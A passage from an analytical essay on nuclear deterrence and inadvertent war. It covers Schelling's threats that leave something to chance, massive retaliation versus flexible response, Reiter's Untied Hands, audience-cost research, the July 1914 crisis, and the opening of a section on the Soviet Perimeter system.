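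A false alarm is different, because the leader believes that the other side has already attacked. Anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence works must think there is a fair chance that a leader would retaliate after a real attack. If he cannot tell a false report from a true one, he is just as likely to retaliate after a false one. The reply from accident therefore still holds for false alarms, and it is strongest when leaders plan to fire before the reported missiles land. A government whose submarines are safe can wait to see whether anything explodes, but one whose missiles are vulnerable may fire first for fear of losing them, and the other side may fear that it will. McDermott (2026) argues that hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence could increase time pressure and misjudgement.

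Unauthorised action comes closest to what Schelling needed. If a government has predelegated the use of nuclear weapons, giving subordinates advance authority to use them in stated circumstances, the leader may not be the one who decides. Pauly and McDermott accept this and show that commanders in conventional wars have often done as they pleased. In September 1944 the head of the British air force told Arthur Harris, who ran the bomber fleet, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris preferred to bomb cities, and in October only 6 per cent of his bomb tonnage went to oil targets. A nuclear-armed officer with the same temperament would be a serious danger, however calmly the president reasoned.

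Yet the officer also has to make a choice, and he is as prone to panic or rage as the leader. The enemy's leader still has to decide how to respond to whatever the officer does. Leaders have also generally resisted handing over control in this way. Like a doomsday machine, predelegation gives a government no leverage if it is secret, and it exposes the government itself to the same danger while the crisis lasts.

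Limited retaliation avoids the problem without relying on chance. A state might destroy one base or one city and threaten to destroy another, so that the opponent gives in to escape further punishment. A rational leader could conceivably order each strike because it stops well short of total destruction. Powell treats this as a separate solution to the credibility problem and models it in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*. It does not defend the threat that leaves something to chance, because it does not depend on anyone losing control.

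Pauly and McDermott think chance plays a part again as soon as the bombs fall, since the side that strikes cannot know which target will provoke all-out retaliation. John F. Kennedy took much the same view during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In a letter to NATO's military commander that October, he wrote that the Soviets would not believe the alliance's nuclear threat until they saw it was ready to fight at a lower level. He listed selective nuclear attacks among the ways NATO might show its will, and he admitted that the allies would "only partially control" how nuclear use developed from there. If a limited strike did lead to all-out war, however, a leader who could have stopped would again have made the final decision.

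Of the three, only false alarms and unauthorised use can start a nuclear war that no correctly informed leader has chosen, and governments try hard to prevent both. Pauly and McDermott recommend requiring two people's consent at every point in the chain of command, longer procedures for checking orders, and hotlines between rivals. These measures would make a crisis safer, but if Schelling was right about where the leverage comes from, they would also reduce a government's leverage. A government that expects to need that leverage therefore has a reason to delay them.

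## The case for keeping a choice: from massive retaliation to flexible response

Schelling's remedies take some or all of the decision away from the leader. Other strategists thought a threat would be more believable if the leader had a sensible way to respond when it failed. A president who can answer a border attack with a few divisions will probably do so, but one who can answer only by destroying the Soviet Union may do nothing. Between 1953 and 1967, American and NATO policy moved from the threat of massive nuclear retaliation toward a wider range of responses.

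### Massive retaliation and its budget

Massive retaliation was partly a way to save money. The National Security Council (1953), the president's committee on foreign and military policy, set it out in a secret paper, NSC 162/2, which President Dwight Eisenhower approved that October. The paper's aim was to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. The government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953 and expected one of $3.8 billion the next year. The council thought American forces were overextended, but feared that a large withdrawal from Europe or the Far East would look like a loss of interest.

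Nuclear weapons seemed to offer a solution. The council wanted a military posture that emphasised the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", with allies supplying most of the ground troops for local wars. If fighting began, the United States would "consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions". The council did not want this policy made public without further consideration.

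Dulles (1954) presented the change to the public in a speech that January, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*. He said Soviet leaders hoped to exhaust the free nations until they reached what Lenin had called "practical bankruptcy". If the United States met every attack where it came, he argued, it would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, with old weapons and new. It would instead depend mainly on a great capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Dulles still saw a role for local defence, but promised "more basic security at less cost".

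Massive retaliation never committed the United States to an automatic nuclear response. TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity* reported Dulles telling journalists that he had not said the United States would retaliate instantly, only that it needed the capacity to do so. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) cites his phrase about places and means as an example of the loopholes leaders leave in their threats. A later policy paper, reproduced in part in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (Wellerstein, 2020), said that the United States would use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President". Eisenhower kept the right to decide, but smaller conventional forces gave him fewer alternatives.

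### Suicide or surrender

The council had noticed the weakness in its own policy. NSC 162/2 predicted that when both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, neither would want to start a general war. As such a war became more destructive, threatening one would do less to prevent local attacks.

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, centred his criticism of massive retaliation on its credibility in *The Requirements of Deterrence* (1954). He argued that an opponent judges a threat partly by what the threatener has done recently. The United States had just fought a limited war in Korea without using nuclear weapons, so Soviet and Chinese leaders would doubt that it would start a nuclear war over a smaller conflict. If they tested the threat, Washington would have to either begin that war or back down in public. Critics summed up the problem as a choice between suicide and surrender.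 Kaufmann wanted the United States to be able to resist a local attack locally, so that its response would be proportionate to the stakes.

General Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, made a similar argument in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960) and called his alternative "flexible response". He had an institutional interest in the conclusion, because the army had lost money and men under Eisenhower while the air force prospered, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

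Kaufmann's argument can be illustrated with a game of Chicken in which the defender loses 1 by giving way and 5 by retaliating all-out. Suppose the defender can also fight locally, which loses it only 0.5 and denies the attacker any gain. The defender now prefers fighting to giving way, so the attacker expects a fight and has no reason to start one. Schelling makes the threat believable by removing the option of giving way, while Kaufmann adds a better option. Kaufmann's method fails if the defender would lose more by fighting locally than by giving way, or if local defence doesn't stop the attacker.

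### One war plan, then several

The nuclear war plan that John F. Kennedy inherited in 1961 gave him very little choice. Eisenhower had approved it in December 1960 as the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, which combined air force and navy nuclear targets. With enough time to prepare, American forces would have fired more than 3,000 nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan would kill millions of Chinese people even if China had no part in the war. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy in September 1961 that the military had designed the plan to be carried out as a whole.

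SIOP-62 was rigid because its designers wanted a coordinated attack that would destroy as much as possible, not because they wanted to impress Moscow. The plan was secret, so its rigidity had the same defect as a secret doomsday machine, which can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, asked for alternatives. The next plan, SIOP-63, allowed the president to attack Soviet nuclear forces without attacking cities, and to spare China or some Eastern European countries. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara said that the United States would aim mainly at the enemy's forces and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy its cities later. The Soviet Union would then have a reason to spare American cities even after a war had begun. Kaufmann, who had become one of McNamara's advisers, helped develop the idea.

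The plan to destroy Soviet missiles had a serious drawback. The Soviet Union had few that could reach America, and the plan would work best if the United States fired first. Soviet leaders might therefore see it as preparation for a surprise attack and decide to fire early. McNamara soon put more public emphasis on America's ability to destroy Soviet society after absorbing an attack. He also enlarged the army from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16, which did more to meet Kaufmann's original objection than any new list of targets.

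### The European objection

NATO's strategy changed more slowly. MC 14/2, which the alliance adopted in 1957, relied on early use of nuclear weapons against any major attack and said that "in no case" did NATO have a concept of limited war with the Soviets. McNamara spent years trying to persuade the allies to replace it. In December 1967 NATO ministers adopted MC 14/3, which provided for three kinds of response:

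- Direct defence would try to stop an attack at the level of fighting the attacker had chosen.
- Deliberate escalation would raise the level of fighting in steps, possibly including limited use of nuclear weapons, to persuade the attacker to stop.
- General nuclear response meant all-out nuclear war.

The document didn't specify when NATO would move from one response to the next. American officials hoped for a long conventional defence, while many Europeans wanted it to be short.

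The Europeans worried that a long conventional war would devastate Europe while American and Soviet territory might escape. They also worried that a careful plan for delaying nuclear war could lead an attacker to think Washington hoped to avoid it altogether. The attacker might then expect a limited fight that it could accept losing.

Both sides had a case, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by taking some territory and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war.

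| NATO's defence | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of taking the territory otherwise | Cost of conventional fighting | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out threat, partly believed | 2% | 100% | 0 | about −10 |
| All-out threat, hardly believed | 0.5% | 100% | 0 | about 5 |
| Strong local defence | 0.2% | 50% | 8 | about −5 |
| Weak local defence | 0.2% | 90% | 3 | about 4 |

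The attacker does not attack if its average payoff is below zero. American reformers thought hardly anyone believed the all-out threat any more and a strong local defence would work better. Many Europeans thought a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war was frightening enough. They feared the alliance would replace that threat with a local defence too weak to stop an attack, because few of their governments wanted to pay for a strong one. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary when NATO adopted MC 14/3, later wrote that it took only 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

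France responded by building its own nuclear weapons, which it first tested in February 1960. General Pierre Gallois, the best-known French advocate of this policy, argued that no country can rely on another to commit suicide for it. He thought a small arsenal would be enough, because France only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth. McNamara said at Ann Arbor that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous, expensive and not credible. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966, which made it easier for the remaining members to adopt flexible response.

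The French solution freed France from relying on extended deterrence. It did little for West Germany, which had renounced the production of nuclear weapons and could ask whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Hamburg.

### Reiter's thesis

The disputes over SIOP-62 and MC 14/3 were about how much choice a president should have. Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that governments nearly always make sure they have a good deal of choice. In his account, leaders prefer a less credible commitment they can escape, because a binding one could draw them into what he calls the wrong war, one the government would rather not fight when the time comes.

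Reiter says states and leaders tie their hands only in narrow circumstances, and then as loosely as they think will work. They are more likely to sink costs, because money already spent doesn't stop anyone from backing down. This conflicts with Fearon's conclusion that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands. Reiter's claim about sunk costs is also hard to reconcile with Altman and Quek's review, which found almost no clear-cut sunk-cost signals. Governments may avoid both tactics.

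Reiter draws much of his evidence from alliances. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets its members stay out of a war without clearly breaking the treaty. He argues that alliances matter mostly because preparing together in peacetime makes their members stronger. Leaders who want to bind themselves more tightly do so through public statements, which they also word carefully. He also denies that governments station small garrisons abroad to bind themselves.

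Reiter's main exception is Vietnam. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson believed that the Manila Pact obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, although the treaty was flexible and he and other presidents had used that flexibility to stay out of other conflicts. Vietnam therefore counts against Reiter's general description but supports his explanation of why leaders fear binding commitments.

### What Article 5 requires

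NATO's founding treaty of 1949 is the best-known example of flexible wording. Article 5 says that the members will consider an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America an attack on them all. Each member must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Many people think the article obliges every member to go to war, but a member could send medical supplies and argue that it had complied. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes, so in the United States Congress keeps the power to declare war.

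The founders chose this wording deliberately. The Brussels Treaty, which Britain, France and three smaller countries had signed a year earlier, required its members to give any member under attack all the military and other aid in their power. American senators would not accept anything close to an automatic duty to fight. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the public in March 1949 that the North Atlantic Treaty would not automatically put the United States at war if someone attacked an ally.

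A commitment can be strong in practice even if its wording is flexible. If the Soviet Union had invaded West Germany and Washington had sent only medical supplies, few allies would have cared that the treaty allowed it. NSC 162/2 stated without qualification that, under existing treaties or policies, an attack on a NATO country would involve the United States in war with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's officials described the country as committed four years after Acheson had explained that war would not be automatic. Reiter can reply that officials make such statements in peacetime and reconsider in a crisis.

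### Do voters punish empty threats?

Public threats might be more binding than treaties because of audience costs. Researchers have looked for these costs in crises, data sets and surveys, with conflicting results.

Snyder and Borghard examined crises after 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, including 54 involving the United States. They then studied in detail the four cases that seemed most favourable to the theory. They found no clear example of a public that opposed military action before a threat and then punished its leader for not carrying out the threat.

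Suez was their clearest test. In October 1956 Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised that July. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. In September, 49 per cent of British respondents had opposed such an ultimatum and 34 per cent had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. In December, 53 per cent thought accepting the ceasefire had been right, while 34 per cent thought the operation should have continued. The Conservatives won the next election with a larger majority.

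Eden resigned in January 1957. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to his health, though they acknowledge that some hawkish Conservatives may have pushed him to resign. Those critics had already wanted a harder line before the ultimatum, so their anger is not clear evidence that an empty threat in itself hurts a leader.

President Jimmy Carter suffered politically when he failed to free the American hostages in Iran. But by March 1980, the month before he threatened military action, 60 per cent of Americans thought he should have acted more forcefully. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public pushed Carter into making threats and punished him because his policy failed. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between democratic and non-democratic great powers and similarly found little evidence that audience costs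 played a crucial part in any of them.

This kind of study has a selection problem. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 15 points of approval for making an empty threat, and the other half only 1 point. The leaders who would lose 15 points don't bluff, so a historian who studies actual bluffs finds an average loss of 1 point. Snyder and Borghard reply that the theory requires leaders to run some risk of punishment, and that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats. The reply is fair, but the leaders who fail to carry out threats may still be the ones with the least to lose.

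Survey experiments avoid the problem by assigning the leader's behaviour at random. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz asked more than a thousand Americans about an imaginary president facing an invasion abroad. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to intervene but did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and many who disapproved cited the president's inconsistency or the country's credibility.

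Later experiments suggest this figure is too high for real politics. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty was much smaller when the president said new information had changed his mind. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that part of the penalty came from people who disliked the threat itself. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* argues that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so we may learn little about foreign policy from their answers. Snyder and Borghard add that a survey draws attention to a broken threat in a way that real news coverage may not.

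Statistical studies have usually asked whether democracies get their way more often than dictatorships. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the data sets behind this research contain many disputes in which nobody made a relevant threat. They conclude that much of the theory's support "does not, in fact, survive close scrutiny" (quoted in Farrell 2012, *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies*). *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* also criticizes researchers for using democracy scores as a substitute for audience costs without directly testing whether the two go together.

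The evidence as a whole suggests that leaders lose some support among voters when they fail to carry out a threat, but that the success or failure of the policy usually affects their support more. A penalty of this size might help persuade a president to send troops or impose sanctions, but hardly to start a nuclear war.

### Does avoiding commitment show that it would fail?

In a largely favourable review of *Untied Hands*, the political scientist Gleditsch calls it a "red flag" that scholars cannot find clear cases of leaders paying audience costs. The most important objection to Reiter's kind of evidence comes from Slantchev, who defended the theory of audience costs in an earlier exchange with Trachtenberg. Trachtenberg had argued that leaders tend to avoid commitments that could generate these costs. But their caution is consistent with the theory, because if breaking a public threat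 is costly, cautious leaders should avoid making one they may not want to carry out. Slantchev also argued that the theory does not say whether democracies are better than dictatorships at generating audience costs, so evidence against a democratic advantage does not refute it.

Reiter largely accepts the point about caution. He says he is not claiming that tying hands could never work, and that states avoid some of the tools precisely because they would bind. So although his history is good evidence of what governments are willing to do, it is weak evidence of what would happen if they bound themselves. If every alliance since 1945 has had an escape clause, there are no fully binding ones to compare them with. Many flexible alliances have coincided with peace, but that doesn't show whether binding ones would have deterred more attacks or dragged their members into more wars.

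Commitment is also a matter of degree. Suppose an attacker will hold back if the chance of retaliation is above one in a thousand. A treaty that raises that chance from one in two thousand to one in five hundred would deter the attacker, yet leave the president almost entirely free to decide whether to retaliate. Schelling could call this commitment successful even though Reiter would call it flexible.

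Reiter also claims that crises carry only trivial risks of inadvertent war, meaning a war no leader had decided to start when the crisis began. This is harder to establish than his claim about treaties. He points out that the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran stopped well short of a wider war, but small risks rarely show up in a short record. None of the 54 American crises that Snyder and Borghard counted led to nuclear war. If all of them were equally dangerous, we could conclude from that record, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk was below about 5.4 per cent per crisis. In the earlier example of a dispute over an ally, neither country would accept a risk much above 2 per cent, so the count alone cannot establish that a crisis is safe enough to enter. Reiter's case depends mostly on other evidence, including records of what leaders ordered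 and why.

He also limits his argument mainly to the years after 1945. He thinks aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications have since made inadvertent war much less likely, and that earlier crises are not closely comparable. This excludes the outbreak of war in 1914, which writers on the dangers of rigid commitment cite most often.

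## The case that rigid plans cause unwanted wars: July 1914

In the summer of 1914 a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a war among Europe's great powers. One influential explanation, lock-in, is that the governments had committed themselves so firmly through alliances and military plans that none had an acceptable way to stop once the first had moved. Cold War strategists took much of their idea of inadvertent war from this account. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article of that name, quotes a 1990 essay in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg wrote that the theory of inadvertent war is rooted "to a quite extraordinary degree" in one reading of that single crisis.

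Deterrent threats can combine to produce an unwanted war even if each makes sense separately. Russia warns that it will mobilise its army if Austria attacks Serbia, Germany warns that it will fight if Russia mobilises, and each government hopes to prevent the step before its own. Suppose a local war would become a general one if four governments in turn carried out such threats. If each has a 50 per cent chance of acting, all four will act about 6 per cent of the time, but if each has a 95 per cent chance, all four will act about 81 per cent of the time. Firmer commitments may make the first step less likely, but they make a general war far more likely once someone has taken it.

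### From the ultimatum to general war

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. In early July Germany promised to support Austria in whatever it did against Serbia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria gives Serbia an ultimatum and 48 hours to accept it. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands, and Austria breaks off relations. Russia and France begin preliminary military measures, largely in secret. |
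| 28 July | Austria declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | The Tsar approves a general mobilisation, cancels it that evening and orders a partial one against Austria alone. |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation at about 6 p.m. |
| 31 July | Germany confirms the Russian order shortly before noon and begins its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. It gives Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and France 18 hours to say whether it will stay neutral. |
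| 1 August | Germany orders general mobilisation and declares war on Russia. France also mobilises. |
| 2 August | Germany demands free passage for its army through Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

Austria declared war on Serbia partly to close off negotiation. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes a German diplomat who said the purpose was "to forestall any attempt at mediation". The Austrian army could not attack in force for another two weeks, so the declaration's main immediate effect was to make it harder for Austria to back down. German officials hoped that Austria would crush Serbia before Russia, France and Britain could intervene, and that the three would then accept the result.

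### Why a Russian order forced a German decision

To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by rail. This could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks. Staff officers planned years in advance which trains would carry which units over which lines, and changing one part of the timetable disrupted the rest.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its planners, first General Alfred von Schlieffen and then his successor Helmuth von Moltke, meant to take advantage of Germany's ability to assemble its army faster than Russia could. A small force would hold the east while most of the army went west through Belgium and defeated France in about six weeks. Those troops would then cross Germany by train to face the Russians.

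Once Russia began to mobilise, each day Germany waited used up part of those six weeks. If it waited too long, it would have to divide its army between two fronts, and its planners believed it would then lose. Russia's order to mobilise over a Balkan dispute therefore put Germany under pressure to attack France, which had no direct part in the dispute.

The route west left Germany even less time. Moltke had dropped Schlieffen's idea of also marching through the Netherlands, so his right wing had to squeeze through Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a vital railway junction. He needed its bridges and tunnels intact, so he had to take the city before the Belgians had prepared their defence. This meant German units had to attack almost as soon as mobilisation began, long before the rest of the army was ready. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but Germany had no plan for doing so.

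According to Van Evera, the planners kept the attack on Liège secret from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and perhaps from the Kaiser too. Like a secret doomsday machine, the planned attack could deter nobody. Germany openly told Russia that Russian mobilisation would lead to German mobilisation, but it did not reveal the attack on Liège, the part of the commitment that left the least time for diplomacy.

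Generals in other countries also thought that a short delay could be disastrous. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Van Evera estimates, from the time each side took to detect the other's secret measures, that a state could have gained at most two to four days by mobilising first. Opinions varied even in Germany, where the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, once suggested that the country could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia, though at other times he wanted to move first.

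Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only against Austria, as a warning. The generals then told him that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways so badly that a general mobilisation could not follow. Russian leaders concluded that they had to either mobilise against Germany as well or give way completely.

### The Kaiser asks for a different war

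On the afternoon of 1 August, soon after Kaiser Wilhelm II had signed the mobilisation order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. In the historian Barbara Tuchman's account, which Van Evera repeats, Moltke replied that this was impossible because "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that the army would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies. By Moltke's own account, the Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, the victorious commander of 1866 and 1870, would have given a different answer.

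The Kaiser and Moltke compromised by agreeing that the army would deploy in the west as planned and might move east later. The Kaiser also stopped a division about to enter Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests. Late that evening King George V explained in a telegram that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

This scene is weak proof that the Kaiser could no longer override the mobilization timetable, though many writers treat it as such. He held back the advance for several hours and let it continue only after the British offer had fallen through. He never had to choose between Moltke's plan and a real chance of keeping France out of the war.

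After the war Hermann von Staabs, who had run the General Staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as a slur on his department. He published a book of charts and timetables to show that, with notice on 1 August, he could have put four of Germany's seven armies in the east by 15 August and left three to defend the west. Van Evera notes that many observers think German officers exaggerated the difficulty. Other historians still think nobody could have recalled or redirected the trains.

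Staabs was defending his reputation, and nobody could test his figures. But even if Moltke was right that Germany would have had to improvise an eastern deployment on 1 August, the General Staff had created this difficulty itself by deciding in 1913 to stop updating its plan for a large deployment in the east.

### Timetables and the belief in attack

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the lock-in view its best-known name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that no government had planned a general war for August 1914, and that leaders ordered mobilisation as a threat, which the timetables turned into war. Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), which John F. Kennedy read before the Cuban crisis.

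Van Evera attributed the rigidity of the plans to a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. The American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown how effectively entrenched defenders could hold off attackers, but European officers mostly ignored this. The French general Ferdinand Foch reasoned that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000, and each man fired once a minute, the attackers would have a surplus of 1,000 bullets a minute. With rifles that fired ten times a minute, the surplus would be 10,000, so he concluded that better weapons helped the attacker. He did not account for defenders shooting from cover at men crossing open ground.

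The belief that a small lead in numbers could win a war made short delays seem fatal. Germany thought it could not let Russia finish mobilising, and Russia thought it could not risk Germany starting to mobilise in secret. Van Evera argues that planners who understood the strength of defence would have prepared flexible plans for a single front. The elder Moltke had planned to defend against France and make a limited attack on Russia. If Germany had kept that plan, the war might have stayed in eastern Europe.

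According to this argument, rigid timetables were dangerous mainly because leaders believed that waiting would leave them vulnerable. A German government with the same railways but more confidence in its defences could have mobilised, held its forces in place and negotiated.

Van Evera also admits evidence against the simplest version of this account. In his view, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. If so, a workable Russian plan for partial mobilisation would not have prevented the war. He suspects that Russian officers exaggerated the obstacles to partial mobilisation because they thought it would leave Russia open to German attack. Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, later said they had known that war with Germany, too, was inevitable.

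### What the leaders knew

In his 1990 essay, Trachtenberg rejected the idea that military demands had overwhelmed the politicians. He wrote that there had been "only an abdication of control". Bethmann could have kept working for peace after weeks of exhausting diplomacy, but chose to let events take their course.

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg argues that the Russians knew from the start how dangerous their early measures were. They tried to keep the measures secret, which they would have had no reason to do if the measures were harmless. A Russian document from November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. Serge Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section, later wrote that war had been "a decided thing" after the government's meeting of 24 July.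 Trachtenberg thinks this perhaps goes too far, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the war took Russia by surprise.

The Germans had also given plain warnings. On 29 July Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, told the Russians that mobilisation against Austria would compel Germany to mobilise against Russia. The Russians who ordered general mobilisation the next day knew how Germany had said it would respond.

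Leaders who chose to run the risk of war could still misjudge how much time they had left to change their minds. Russian leaders seem to have hoped that even their general mobilisation could stay secret for a while, but the next morning the German ambassador astonished officials at the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red mobilisation posters already on the streets. In Berlin, Bethmann understood that mobilisation meant war, but if Van Evera is right about Liège, he did not know how soon the army had to cross the Belgian frontier.

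The clearest evidence that they still had a choice comes from the night of 29 July. In St Petersburg, the Tsar received a telegram from the Kaiser and cancelled a general mobilisation he had approved, and his generals obeyed. In Berlin, Bethmann learned that Russia was mobilising against Austria. According to Trachtenberg, he had backed Austria until then because he thought the Russians were bluffing. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he sent Vienna a demand to accept a negotiated settlement, and refused to let Austria drag Germany into "a world conflagration". In Van Evera's account, the same news of Russian mobilisation apparently led Germany to decide on an attack.

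Neither attempt to stop lasted. The Tsar gave in to Sazonov and the generals the next afternoon. That evening, before reliable news of Russia's general mobilisation had reached Berlin, Bethmann promised the German generals a decision on military measures by noon on 31 July. Austria had still not agreed to negotiate. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would not support them if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but his offer also came too late.

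Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short diplomacy that might have led to an agreement. He points out, however, that the diplomacy had become serious only because the military measures made war look likely. Bethmann put no real pressure on Austria until Russia mobilised. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance are supposed to work this way, and Russia's did for a few hours. But the preparations that persuaded Bethmann to seek a settlement also persuaded his generals that they could not wait for one. Trachtenberg thinks nobody could have known beforehand which effect would be stronger.

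### Did Germany want a war?

Other historians think German leaders took the decisive step weeks earlier, when they encouraged Austria to act. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, drew on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, and concluded that the chancellor took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in which Austria would defeat Serbia, and accepting a possible war with Russia and France in the hope of splitting their alliance. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who did most to reopen the debate in the 1960s, went further, arguing that Germany's leaders welcomed a continental war and delayed mobilisation so that Russia would take the blame.

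German documents give this view considerable support. Russia had begun a programme that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent over four years. On 18 July Jagow wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk one if the occasion arose. He later recalled that Moltke had urged him that spring to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war".

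Other evidence suggests that the German government was not following a prepared plan for war. Moltke asked Austria to concentrate its army against Russia only at the last minute, and the Austrians refused. Germany was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, and the historian Niall Ferguson thinks it could have spent more. Trachtenberg adds that some French generals were just as eager for war. On 30 July General Édouard de Castelnau wrote that France would never find a better strategic occasion. Jervis and colleagues summarise a reply by the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that Russia and France mobilised because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. If Copeland is right, historians have spent too much effort on the exact order of the mobilisations.

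Whether the war was inadvertent depends heavily on what Germany wanted in early July. If Copeland is right, it was not, because Germany preferred a continental war to peace before the crisis became acute. If Jarausch is right, Germany deliberately risked a war it had not decided to start. That still fits the usual definition of inadvertent war, as does Trachtenberg's account, even though he insists that leaders made a choice at the end. In Van Evera's view, German leaders probably preferred the existing peace to a war that included Britain, but preferred a war against France and Russia alone to the existing peace. On that reading, the unwanted part of the war was British intervention, which the German plan to go through Belgium helped cause.

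Evidence about German preferences is limited because Austria did not accept mediation on 30 July, so Bethmann and the Kaiser never had to decide how to respond if it did. Records of the army's thinking are thin, partly because an air raid destroyed much of the Prussian army archive in 1945. Most of the surviving memoirs are by men who had reason to blame someone else. Politicians could say that the generals had left them no choice, and Trachtenberg objects to the lock-in view partly because it makes that excuse seem credible.

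Showing that the plans themselves caused the war would require a case in which a leader firmly decided to stop and could not. The Kaiser's request of 1 August comes closest, but the offer behind it was a mistake. The earlier Balkan crises count against the idea that rigid plans were enough by themselves. In 1912 Germany already intended to attack France first, and Austria secretly mobilised troops near the Russian border, yet no general war followed. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a discussion among four historians, starts from the fact that governments had managed those crises. But Russian officers had failed to detect the Austrian mobilisation in 1912 and resolved not to be caught out again, which made things worse.

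In *The Outbreak of the First World War*, Levy and Vasquez point out the problem with testing a theory on a case that helped to shape it. Writers built much of the theory of inadvertent war from July 1914, so its fit with that crisis adds little support. A fairer test would examine how often leaders managed to stop short of war in later crises when they also believed they had only days or hours to act.

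## Has any state handed retaliation to a machine? The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, was supposed to let the Soviet Union retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders before they could order a response. The United States had begun to station accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. As a result, by the end of 1983 Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions, whereas leaders in July 1914 believed they had hours or days to act. Many people know Perimeter as the Dead Hand and think of it as a real version of Herman Kahn's doomsday machine.

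### How Perimeter worked

The project began well before the Pershings arrived. Missilery.info, a website on Soviet missiles, reports that a government decree of 30 August 1974 assigned it to the Yuzhnoye design bureau. The bureau had to build a command rocket, a missile whose powerful radio transmitter would broadcast launch orders to other missiles as it flew over the country.

Such a rocket is useful because the normal chain of command depends on a few command posts surviving. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes the missile forces' central command post as a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty. An attacker who destroyed such posts might stop most of the surviving missiles from firing.

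The fullest public description of the launch sequence is the journalist Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), which draws largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system.

1. A high official switches Perimeter on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
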